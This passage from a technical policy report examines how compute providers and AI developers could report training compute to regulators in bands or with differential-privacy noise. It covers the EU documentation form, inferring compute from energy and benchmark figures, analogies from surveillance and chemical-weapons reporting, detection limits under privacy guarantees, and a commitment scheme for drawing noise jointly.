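Rounding to significant figures produces much narrower bands of uneven width. With one significant figure, 9 × 10²⁴ covers 8.5 to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a ratio of about 1.1. But 1 × 10²⁵ covers 0.95 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a ratio of about 1.6, and that range includes the threshold.

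### Where to put the edges

Even when providers round down, reporting in powers of ten puts Cedar and Damson in the same band, although Cedar is at 20% of the threshold and Damson is at 92%. A tenfold band that ends at the threshold includes every customer from 10% to 100% of it. The regulator learns that Cedar and Damson deserve more attention than Alder, but has no reason to call Damson first.

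An extra edge inside that band would separate them. The table shows three possible positions for the edge and how much each discloses to a recipient who starts with the range from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Extra edge (FLOP) | Damson's band (FLOP) | Bits disclosed about Cedar | Bits disclosed about Damson |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 to 10 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 | 3.0 |
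| 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 to 10 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 to 10 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 | 5.4 |

The closer the edge is to the threshold, the better it identifies customers like Damson and the less it reveals about customers like Cedar. But the regulator learns more about Damson from an edge at 8 × 10²⁴ than from a figure accurate to within 30%, which discloses 3.9 bits. A customer can also fall in the narrow range between that edge and the threshold by accident.

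Measurement error limits how narrow a useful band can be. A developer whose estimate may be off by 30% can't be sure which band the true figure falls in if the estimate is close to an edge. If estimates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 27% of them are that close when each band's upper edge is 10 times its lower edge, and 54% when it is 3.2 times. When the ratio is below about 1.86, every estimate is too close to an edge. The band from 8 to 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore make sense only for a provider with accurate totals. An edge at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP seems the best of the three, since it separates the two customers and leaves a band just wide enough for rough estimates.

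A customer reveals more about its usage when it changes bands than when it stays in one. Suppose the recipient knows that Damson's usage never grows by more than 20% a quarter. When Damson first moves above 10²⁵ FLOP, its new total must be between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵. Adding up the bands of several workloads creates a different problem, which matters mainly for split runs.

### The EU's documentation form

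The most detailed official use of bands for AI models is in the EU. Developers who sign its voluntary code of practice must keep a standard set of facts about each model, and they can record them in the *Model Documentation Form*. The form has separate columns for the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models), for national authorities and for downstream companies, which build the model into their own products. These are the items that bear on compute:

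| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | The same range |
| Size of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days for each type of chip, to at least one significant figure | Under 1 month, 1–3, 3–6 or over 6 months | Nothing |
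| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| How the developer measured compute | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Training energy | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Nothing |
| How the developer measured energy | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Compute for a benchmark task with the finished model | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Nothing |

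For a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Office could get that figure, and a national authority would get 10²⁵. The form doesn't specify whether developers should round down or to the nearest power of ten, so a model with 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be reported to a national authority as being on either side of the EU threshold. The two significant figures in the AI Office's version can also make the estimate look more accurate than it is, since the Commission accepts an error of 30%.

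The AI Office can check the compute figure against the chip-days, but national authorities can't because they have no chip-day figures. At 40% utilization, 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 700,000 days of H100 time, so a developer who reported 200,000 would have to explain the discrepancy.

The ranges for parameter counts are 1–500 million, 500 million–5 billion, 5–15 billion, 15–50 billion, 50–100 billion, 100–500 billion, 500 billion–1 trillion and more than 1 trillion. Above the lowest range, each range's upper limit is 2 to 10 times its lower limit, except for the top range, which has no upper limit. A model with 267 billion parameters falls in the 100–500 billion range.

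National authorities have less need for precise compute figures, because the AI Office is responsible for the 10²⁵ threshold. Under the code, these authorities get information mainly to check high-risk AI systems that one company has built on another's model, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Transparency Chapter*. A reporting scheme can give recipients different levels of detail without using bands.

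### Inferring compute from energy

A band protects a figure only if the recipient can't work the figure out from something else. The form's energy entry makes this possible, because national authorities can receive it to two significant figures. If E is the energy, p the average power per chip including overheads, and s the useful speed of one chip, then

C = (E / p) × s

Suppose a developer reports 24,000 MWh. If each chip and its share of the servers, network and cooling draw 1.4 kW, the run took 24,000,000 kWh / 1.4 kW ≈ 17.1 million chip-hours. At a useful speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that comes to

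17.1 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Both assumptions are reasonable for the H100. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 watts, and its standard eight-chip server at up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. Another 10% for cooling and power losses brings this to 1.4 kW. Servers often run below their rated maximum, so the actual power per chip may be lower, which would raise the estimate of compute.

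The estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from 24,000 MWh assumes that each H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed. Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply a lower speed. The company used 30.84 million H100-hours for about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU. At that speed, 24,000 MWh would imply 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The type of chip matters as much as how well the developer used it. All rows in the table assume 16-bit numbers, and the rows for other chips assume 40% utilization and 10% overhead on the maker's server rating.

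| Assumption | Power per chip | Useful speed (FLOP per second) | Compute from 24,000 MWh (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, central estimate | 1.4 kW | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| H100, high power and 20% utilization | 1.6 kW | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| H100, low power and 60% utilization | 1.1 kW | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| A100, an older chip | 0.9 kW | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| B200, a newer chip | 2.0 kW | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

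A recipient who knows only the energy can therefore place the run between about 1.1 and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training in 8-bit numbers could roughly double the upper figure, which would widen the range to a little less than a factor of ten. But every estimate in the table is above 10²⁵, so the recipient can tell from the energy that the run crossed the EU threshold. They could not tell this from a reported figure of 10²⁵ if it was unclear how the figure had been rounded.

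National authorities can also request the developer's descriptions of how it measured compute and energy. These may name the chips if the developer estimated either figure from its hardware. If the authority learns that the chips were H100s and can narrow the power per chip to 1.2–1.5 kW and the speed per chip to 3.4–4.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the range for training compute shrinks to 2.0–3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It can also estimate the size of the cluster. If training took three to six months, 17.1 million chip-hours corresponds to between 3,900 and 7,800 chips running throughout.

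### A shorter route through the benchmark task

The form's benchmark entry weakens the bands even more. It covers the compute that the finished model needs for a stated task, and one of the form's examples of a task is generating 100,000 tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so

P ≈ benchmark compute / (2 × number of tokens)

For the model with 267 billion parameters, the developer would report about 5.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A national authority could divide that figure by 200,000 and get 265 billion parameters, although the form gives only a range of 100 to 500 billion. The earlier caveats about mixture-of-experts models and long texts also apply.

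The authority can then estimate training compute without using energy data. If the developer rounds 1.5 × 10¹³ training tokens to 2 × 10¹³, the true number could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 × 10¹³. Assuming the model processed each token once, C ≈ 6 × P × D gives a training compute between 2.4 and 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The top of this range is only 1.7 times the bottom, whereas reporting only the order of magnitude was supposed to leave a factor of 10 between them.

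The form's bands thus do little to stop a national authority that has all these items, and the main protection is legal. Under the code, authorities get the information only when the AI Office requests it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary, and the recipients must keep the answers confidential. A national authority might never hold the energy, benchmark and data figures for the same model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

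Technical protection would require equally coarse bands for all the related figures. For example, reporting energy as 10,000 to 100,000 MWh would remove most of the information that the energy calculation adds, but also make the figure less useful for studying AI's environmental effects.

### What the first training-data filings show

Developers have also begun to report publicly in bands, though for training data rather than compute. The EU requires them to publish a summary of the data they trained each model on. For text, they tick one of three boxes, with the boundaries at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. Images, audio and video also have three bands each.

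In July 2026, Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared 11 entries from nine developers. Six were in the top band for text, five in the middle band and none in the lowest. With pᵢ as the share of filings in band i, the average information per filing is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = (6/11) × 0.87 + (5/11) × 1.14 ≈ 0.99 bits

Three equally common answers would give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. Nobody used the lowest band, so the answers showed only whether a figure was above or below 10 trillion tokens.

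The top band included the most advanced models of Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta at the time of their filings, as well as SmolLM3-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. The upper limit of the middle band is 10,000 times its lower limit. Bria, a developer in that band, volunteered a much more precise figure of up to 19.2 billion tokens.

If a model's size is known, a tick in the top band gives a minimum for its training compute. If the developer used all the data, training SmolLM3-3B took at least 6 × 3 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. For Apertus-70B, a Swiss open model in the same band, the minimum is 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 23 times as much, so models in the same data band can differ widely in training compute.

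The average of 0.99 bits comes from 11 entries that are not a random sample, and three of them are versions of Microsoft's Phi model. Counting those three as one leaves six entries in the top band and three in the middle, which lowers the average to 0.92 bits. The answers are also unaudited. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, graded Microsoft's Phi-4 document D for transparency and F for usefulness, and weren't sure Microsoft had meant it as the required summary.

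The average also applies to a reader who knows how common each answer is but nothing about the model. A reader who is already 95% sure that a leading company will tick the top box learns only about 0.29 bits on average. Later filings support that expectation. OpenAI ticked the top box for text, images, audio and video in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Anthropic ticked it for text in its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

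The comparison of 11 is an early snapshot, because the number of filings has grown quickly. Blankvoort and colleagues found none from the leading companies in January. The AI Accountability Lab counted 39 in all by 7 August, just after enforcement began (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80, and the lab believes another 46 models should have one.

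### Trade secrets and the rightsholders' objections

The European Commission deliberately chose wide bands for its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission explains there that the law calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and that it had to weigh openness against trade secrets. Developers therefore don't have to reveal the exact mix of their data, only its size "amongst three very broad ranges" for each type of content, added up across all sources.

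Some caution is justified because the number of tokens helps a competitor calculate a model's size. But this doesn't explain why the top band starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit. Splitting it at 30 trillion would still leave competitors with a threefold range for models between 10 and 30 trillion. If three of the six models in the top band had fallen on each side of the split, the average information per filing would have risen from 0.99 to 1.54 bits. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, expected pressure for finer bands as more models reach the top one. The Commission has left itself room to revise the template.

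Organizations of authors, publishers and performers said they were dissatisfied with the template, the code and the guidelines. Their *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) was published by IFPI, the recording industry's international association. The European Federation of Journalists complained in *AI* (2025) that developers have to name only the top 10% of the web domains they scraped and can invoke trade secrets to avoid disclosure.

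These objections are mostly about the sources of the data. A journalist who wants to know whether a company copied her articles gains nothing from learning that it used 12 trillion tokens rather than 50 trillion. Narrower bands would help researchers and regulators compare models, but would hardly help rightsholders.

### American bands for national security requests

Technology companies were publishing figures in bands before AI developers were. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, an American company that receives secret government demands for customer data may report their number only in fixed ranges, using one of four formats. The most detailed format lists several kinds of demand separately, in bands of 1,000 that start with 0–999. The least detailed combines all demands for a whole year in bands of 100, and the company must wait another year to publish it. Companies get narrower bands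 in return for fewer categories and a longer delay. A compute regulator could offer a similar trade, for example by publishing wide bands after one quarter and narrower ones after two years, when the model is probably obsolete.

The bands protect the government's investigations, and the companies want to reveal more. The government and the company both know the exact numbers, so only the public has to rely on the bands. Twitter sued in 2014 because it wanted to publish exact numbers, including zeros for kinds of demands it had not received. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled that the restriction was constitutional. The court accepted that exact figures could help foreign adversaries work out which platforms the government was watching and how closely. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

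Because these bands all have the same width, they hide small numbers much better than large ones. A company with 3 demands and one with 900 both report 0–999, while a company with 50,500 reveals its number to within about 1%. Reporting compute in bands of 10²⁵ FLOP would have the same effect. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Damson would all be in the lowest band, and the recipient would know Elm's total to within about 20%. That would suit a regulator who cares about the size of the largest runs and wants to leave everyone else alone, but it would not distinguish Damson from Alder, Birch or Cedar.

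### Production ranges under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to compute reporting, since its inspectors look for dangerous uses of chemicals that industry needs in large amounts. Phosgene was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, governments declare each site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical in Schedule 3, the category that includes phosgene. They give the site's production in one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or more than 100,000.

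The boundary at 200 tonnes is also the level above which a site becomes subject to inspection, so inspectors can tell from the range alone which sites qualify. Rounding down has the same advantage for a compute threshold of 10²⁵. Governments have to declare the actual quantities for Schedule 2 chemicals, which are more dangerous and have fewer commercial uses.

The ranges protect chemical companies' business information, because other member governments routinely receive the declarations and some have competing industries. A company's own government needs figures from its sites to calculate national totals. Inspectors of Schedule 3 sites can see production records if they and the host government agree that this would help.

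The national totals create a weakness like the one in the EU form. Governments must declare how much of each Schedule 3 chemical the whole country produced, as a quantity rather than a range. If a country has only one phosgene plant, the national total equals that plant's production.

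## Adding calibrated noise to one customer's figure

Bands have fixed edges, so a customer just below an edge and a customer just above it always get different reports. A provider can avoid such edges by adding a random amount, positive or negative, to each total before reporting it. If x is the customer's compute and Y is the random amount, the report is

M(x) = x + Y

The recipient may know exactly how the provider generates the noise Y, but must not know the value the provider drew. How much the noise hides depends on its size and the shape of its distribution. Differential privacy is the standard way to state this protection precisely.

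### The guarantee

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues set out the definition in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), where they called it ε-indistinguishability. It compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in the fact that the guarantee protects. Such data sets are called neighbors. A reporting method M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbors and every set S of possible reports,

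P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The rule also holds with D and D′ exchanged, so at ε = 1 no report can be more than about 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 times. Dwork and colleagues treat the right ε as a policy choice, which mathematics does not determine.

Differential privacy usually protects people whose records go into a statistic, so neighboring data sets differ in one person's record. In a usage report on one customer, the whole data set is a single number, so someone has to decide which pairs of numbers count as neighbors. This choice matters as much as ε. If all possible totals are neighbors, the guarantee covers everything about the customer's usage. If only totals within 10²⁴ FLOP of each other are neighbors, the guarantee covers small differences and gives much less protection to large ones.

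When all totals are neighbors, a report can multiply the probability of any particular total by at most e^ε. It therefore discloses at most log₂(e^ε) ≈ 1.44 × ε bits, on the same scale used for thresholds and bands.

### The Laplace mechanism

To choose the amount of noise, the provider first works out the sensitivity, Δ, which is the largest difference between the figures of two neighbors. It then draws Y from a Laplace distribution with scale

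λ = Δ / ε

The probability density of this distribution at y is (1 / 2λ) × exp(−|y| / λ). It peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Half of all draws are within 0.69λ of zero and 95% are within 3λ. The chance that the noise exceeds a positive amount t is

P(Y > t) = ½ × exp(−t / λ)

The proof that this works is short. Suppose that the provider reports r, and that the true total could be x or x′. The ratio of the two probability densities at r is

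exp(−|r − x| / λ) / exp(−|r − x′| / λ) ≤ exp(|x − x′| / λ) ≤ exp(Δ / λ) = e^ε

The first inequality holds because r can be at most |x − x′| closer to one total than to the other. The second holds because neighbors differ by at most Δ.

### Other noise, and anonymity

Other noise of the same average size may not give this guarantee. Suppose the provider draws Y evenly from the range between −2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its average size is 10²⁴, the same as for Laplace noise with that scale. But a report of 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP then proves that the customer used at least 1.05 × 10²⁵ and so crossed the threshold. With Laplace noise, no report completely rules out any total. Dwork and colleagues note that an earlier definition, which measured privacy by the size of the noise, failed because it ignored what someone who knew the data's distribution could infer.

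Differential privacy also differs from anonymity. An anonymous report hides the customer's name but may contain an exact figure that identifies it, as 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would identify Elm. A differentially private report can name Elm because it protects the figure. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for NIST, the US standards institute, which says the guidelines should help organizations think more consistently about vendors' claims, such as a guarantee that nobody could re-identify a person in a database. Differential privacy guarantees less than that, because it only limits how much a report can improve a guess, and the improvement can be great when ε is large.

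### Hiding any usage up to 10²⁶ FLOP

For the guarantee to cover a customer's whole usage, the provider needs to cap the total it counts, since otherwise Δ would be infinite. Wasserman and Zhou also point out in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (2008) that the method is hard to extend to unbounded data. Suppose the provider counts any total above 10²⁶ FLOP as 10²⁶. At ε = 1, the noise then has a scale of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold.

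The regulator flags every customer whose reported figure is above 10²⁵ FLOP. It flags Alder if the noise exceeds 9.97 × 10²⁴, which has a probability of ½ × exp(−0.0997) ≈ 45%. It flags Elm unless the noise is below −5 × 10²⁵, so the probability is 1 − ½ × exp(−0.5) ≈ 70%. The table also gives the results for a scale of 10²⁴ and adds an invented sixth customer just above the threshold.

| Customer | True total (FLOP) | Chance of a flag, scale 10²⁶ | Chance of a flag, scale 10²⁴ |
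|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10²² | 45% | 0.002% |
| Birch | 4 × 10²³ | 45% | 0.003% |
| Cedar | 2 × 10²⁴ | 46% | 0.02% |
| Damson | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 50% | 22% |
| Just above | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 70% |
| Elm | 6 × 10²⁵ | 70% | Almost 100% |

With a scale of 10²⁶, the report is nearly useless for finding crossings, because it flags even Alder almost half the time. Nearly half of Alder's reported figures are negative, which actual usage can't be. The provider can replace negative figures with zero without weakening the guarantee, because this doesn't require the true total.

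Randomizing the yes-or-no answer works better than adding noise to the figure. In randomized response, the provider checks whether the customer crossed the threshold, gives the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), and otherwise gives the wrong one. At ε = 1, the answer is right 73% of the time. Elm's chance of a flag rises from 70% to 73%, and Alder's falls from 45% to 27%, under the same privacy guarantee. The method does better because it leaves out the amount, which a regulator checking a threshold does not need.

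Even so, a false alarm rate of 27% is far too high. The provider with 1,000 customers, 3 of whom crossed the threshold, would send the regulator about 268 false flags and 2 real ones.

### Hiding only small changes

A weaker guarantee needs less noise. *Blowfish Privacy* (He, Machanavajjhala and Ding, 2013) lets the data publisher write a policy listing which pairs of values a recipient must not be able to tell apart. One such policy, the distance threshold, protects only values that are close together. If the provider protects differences of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, the noise scale at ε = 1 is 10²⁴ FLOP.

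This is enough to clear Alder, Birch and Cedar almost every time and to catch Elm. The errors occur near the threshold, where the regulator flags Damson 22% of the time and misses a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP 30% of the time. The regulator can change the balance by flagging at a different reported figure:

- **Flag above 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.** Damson's chance of a flag falls to 5%, but the chance of catching the run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ falls to 18%.
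- **Flag above 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.** The regulator catches that run 95% of the time, but also flags Damson 82% of the time.

A regulator that accepts the European Commission's 30% tolerance for estimates could also accept noise of this size. With a flag at 10²⁵ FLOP, the chance of an error is above 5% only for totals between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.23 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a narrower range than the tolerance already leaves in doubt. The two kinds of error together would widen the uncertain range.

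But Elm gets hardly any protection. Its reported figure will be within 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5%, of the truth 95% of the time. As *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) explains, the guarantee for values several protected steps apart weakens to ε multiplied by the number of steps. Elm and Cedar are 58 steps apart, which gives an ε of 58. At that level, a report can be so much more likely for Elm than for Cedar that nobody would confuse the two.

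The provider could instead hide proportional changes in the total by adding the noise to its logarithm. If it wants to hide any change by a factor of up to 1.3, the sensitivity is ln 1.3 ≈ 0.26, and 95% of reports are within a factor of 2.2 of the truth. Elm's report would usually fall between 2.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which hides much more about its budget than an error of 5%. The regulator would still miss Elm less than 0.1% of the time, but it would flag Damson 36% of the time and miss the run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP 42% of the time. This design is better for a regulator interested mainly in very large runs.

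### The limit on detection

The regulator cannot remove these errors by processing the reports more cleverly. Suppose there are two neighboring cases, one in which the customer crossed the threshold and one in which it didn't. Any rule the regulator uses to turn a report into a flag has a false alarm rate, a, and a probability, d, of detecting the crossing.

The definition applies to the set of reports that lead to a flag. A flag can therefore be at most e^ε times as likely after a crossing as without one:

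d ≤ e^ε × a

It also applies to the reports that do not lead to a flag. Their probability is 1 − a without a crossing and 1 − d after one, so

1 − a ≤ e^ε × (1 − d), which gives d ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − a)

Both conditions have to hold, so d can't exceed the smaller of e^ε × a and 1 − e^−ε × (1 − a). Wasserman and Zhou proved the first condition, and Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that the two together are equivalent to the definition of differential privacy. The table shows the highest possible detection rate.

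| ε | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 5.5% | 22% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 54% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 37% | 89% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% | 96% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

At ε = 1 and a false alarm rate of 5%, no method can detect more than 13.6% of crossings. The provider with 1,000 customers would produce about 50 false flags and detect, on average, fewer than 0.5 of its 3 real crossings. Randomized response exactly reaches the limit for its false alarm rate of 27%, because its detection rate of 73% is e times as high. Laplace noise with a scale of 10²⁶ falls short of the limit, which is 80% at Alder's false alarm rate of 45%, because the regulator catches Elm only 70% of the time.

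### Why hiding a crossing prevents its detection

These results support a general argument against using differential privacy to find large training runs:

1. The guarantee treats "this customer crossed the threshold" and "this customer did not" as neighboring cases.
2. The regulator decides whom to flag from the provider's report alone.
3. No calculation on the report can separate the two cases better than the report itself does.
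4. Reliable detection means catching most crossings while rarely flagging anyone else.
5. If ε is small enough to hide a crossing, the limit rules out reliable detection.

A guarantee that hides whether a customer crossed the threshold therefore also prevents the regulator from reliably finding out. Kairouz and colleagues prove the claim about further calculations. The rest of the argument depends on choices about ε, other evidence and whom to protect.

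A larger ε would let the system detect crossings, but only because it would no longer hide them. Detecting 95% of crossings with 1% false alarms requires an ε of at least ln 95 ≈ 4.55. A flag could then multiply the odds of a crossing by 95, so a recipient who had thought a crossing 10% likely would think it 91% likely after seeing the flag.

The report adds little even when the regulator has other evidence. If power records or an informant had already led the regulator to put the chance that the customer crossed the threshold at 50%, a report at ε = 1 could raise it to 73% at most. This limit applies to a single report on a single customer. A [total over many customers](#) can be useful despite the noise, and a recipient can learn more from repeated reports on the same customer than from one.

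### Protecting only ordinary usage

A natural reply is that customers who cross the threshold have no claim to secrecy about it, so the guarantee should cover only the others. Doudalis, Kotsogiannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, developed a guarantee of this kind. A policy first divides records into sensitive and non-sensitive ones. In compute reporting, totals up to the threshold T would be sensitive and larger ones would not. The method then has to satisfy

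P(M(x) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in S)

whenever x is sensitive, while x′ can be any other total. Unlike in ordinary differential privacy, the rule need not hold with x and x′ exchanged if x′ is above the threshold.

This removes the condition d ≤ e^ε × a and leaves only d ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − a). A system with no false alarms can then detect up to 1 − e^−ε of crossings, or 63% at ε = 1, whereas under ordinary differential privacy it can't detect any.

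Doudalis and colleagues give a simple method that reaches this limit. It releases each non-sensitive record unaltered with probability 1 − e^−ε and never releases a sensitive one. That probability is 63% at ε = 1, 39% at 0.5 and about 9.5% at 0.1. At ε = 1, the provider would report Elm's exact total 63% of the time and would never report the other four customers. If 3 of 1,000 customers crossed the threshold, the regulator would learn of about 2 on average and receive no false flags.

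The method withholds some non-sensitive records to prevent what Doudalis and colleagues call an exclusion attack. They describe a building that tracks people's locations but keeps visits to the smokers' lounge secret. If the system withholds Bob's location only when he is in the lounge, a missing location reveals that he is there. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that random withholding helps because a missing record might be non-sensitive.

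This protection doesn't seem worthwhile for compute. It makes the regulator miss 37% of crossings so that the absence of a report doesn't prove that a customer stayed below the threshold, a fact few customers need to hide.

Another policy that He and colleagues describe fits better. It divides the possible values into groups and lets the recipient learn which group a value belongs to, but not where it lies within the group. With one group below the threshold and one above, a plain threshold report satisfies this policy at ε = 0, because all totals in a group produce the same report. The reply therefore succeeds, because the argument assumes that the guarantee must hide crossings, and under this policy it doesn't have to. But if the regulator may know who crossed, the provider can report that without adding noise.

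*How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) objects that one-sided privacy can reveal whether a sensitive record was present. In the paper's example, the output always reveals this, but the example breaks the one-sided rule because it would require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0, which is impossible. A weaker version of the objection is correct. If the provider releases Elm's total, the recipient knows for certain that it was not sensitive, which is the purpose of the report in compute reporting.

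### When a flag depends on other customers

Asif and colleagues address a harder problem, in which a record counts as anomalous only by comparison with others. In their main example, a record is an anomaly if at most β records, including itself, lie within a distance r of it. Flagging a record therefore reveals something about the records near it, and a fixed list of protected records does not prevent this.

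Sensitive privacy protects every record that is normal or would become normal if someone added or removed up to k records. Two data sets are neighbors only if they differ in one such record. Records far from normal get weaker protection, which lets the method identify them more accurately.

The researchers tested this on five data sets at ε = 0.1 and compared it with the best possible method under ordinary differential privacy. When two neighboring cases have different true answers, that method must have an error probability of at least 1 / (1 + e^ε) ≈ 47.5% in one of them. Recall is the share of anomalies that a method finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

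| Data set | Records | Recall, ordinary | Recall, sensitive privacy | Precision, sensitive privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card transactions | 284,807 | 53% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Mammography | 11,183 | 53% | 99.8% | 20% |
| Thyroid | 3,772 | 53% | 90% | 31% |

The gain in recall is impressive, but on the mammography data four out of five flags were wrong. The results measure agreement with the anomaly rule applied without noise, so they do not show how many fraudulent payments or tumors the method would find.

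A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't need this method, because Elm's status does not depend on what Damson does. Asif and colleagues accept that a fixed protected group works in such cases. But if the threshold were a tenth of the largest known run, and that run were Elm's, a flag on another customer would reveal an upper limit on Elm's total, so the provider would have to consider both customers' privacy together.

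### False accusations

A flag is weak evidence when noise can push an innocent customer over the threshold. Suppose the noise scale is 10²⁴ FLOP and the regulator thinks a customer is equally likely to have used 9.2 × 10²⁴ or 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A flag raises the probability that the customer crossed the threshold from 50% to 76%. If the regulator penalized every such customer it flagged, about a quarter of those penalized would be innocent, so it should question a customer before imposing any penalty based on a noisy report.

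In *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015) present an algorithm for an agency searching a social network for members of a targeted group, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease. The agency can confirm membership only through a costly investigation. The algorithm scores people by how closely they are connected to known members and adds Laplace noise to the scores when it looks for a new cluster. The agency investigates people in the resulting order and names only those whose membership it confirms, so suspicion alone does not lead to an accusation. In experiments on two large social networks, the algorithm found almost as many members as a search without noise.

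In this design, noise can lead to an unnecessary investigation, but it can't put an innocent person on the final list. The privacy guarantee covers whom people outside the targeted group are in contact with, but not the fact that they are outside it.

Using the same design for a simple threshold would make little sense, because the provider can check the exact total with almost no effort. The design could be useful for questions that take a lot of work to answer, such as whether Elm used its 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one training run or a hundred smaller jobs. Noisy figures could then help decide which customers to examine first.

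### Who should draw the noise

A dishonest provider can also blame the noise for a false report. Suppose a provider reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Elm and an auditor later finds that the true total was 6 × 10²⁵. With a noise scale of 10²⁶, an honest provider would report a figure that low or lower 30% of the time, so the auditor could not prove that the provider lied. With a scale of 10²⁴, the probability is less than one in 10²², so the excuse would not be credible. Even at that scale, the provider could still hide a smaller lie. Reporting 9.5 × 10²⁴ for a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ requires noise of only −10²⁴, and 18% of honest draws are at least that low.

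A provider can also cheat without inventing a number, by drawing the noise repeatedly and reporting the result it prefers. For the run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a single draw has a 30% chance of hiding that the run crossed the threshold. With ten draws, the chance that at least one hides it is 97%.

Who draws the noise therefore matters. The customer has the strongest reason to cheat. OpenDP's *The Local Model* describes people adding noise to their own data before sending it, which protects them even from a collector they distrust. This method suits a survey of phone users better than the supervision of companies that may want to evade a rule. A provider has less reason to cheat, unless it wants to keep a large customer or belongs to the same company as the developer. The regulator can't draw the noise alone, because it could subtract the noise from the report and recover the exact total.

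Dwork and colleagues assume a trusted server that holds the data and adds the noise. An independent auditor or statistical office could play that role, but it would need everyone's exact figures and would become an attractive target for spies and hackers. A better arrangement might be for the provider and the regulator to generate the noise jointly, using a standard cryptographic tool called a commitment, which fixes a number without revealing it:

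1. The provider commits to the customer's exact total and to a secret random number between 0 and 1, say 0.35.
2. The regulator then sends its own random number, say 0.55.
3. The provider adds the two and drops any whole number from the sum, which gives u = 0.90.
4. A published formula turns u into Laplace noise. For u above ½, it is Y = −λ × ln(2 − 2u), which here gives 1.61λ.
5. The provider reports the total plus the noise. With λ = 10²⁴, Damson's 9.2 × 10²⁴ becomes 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

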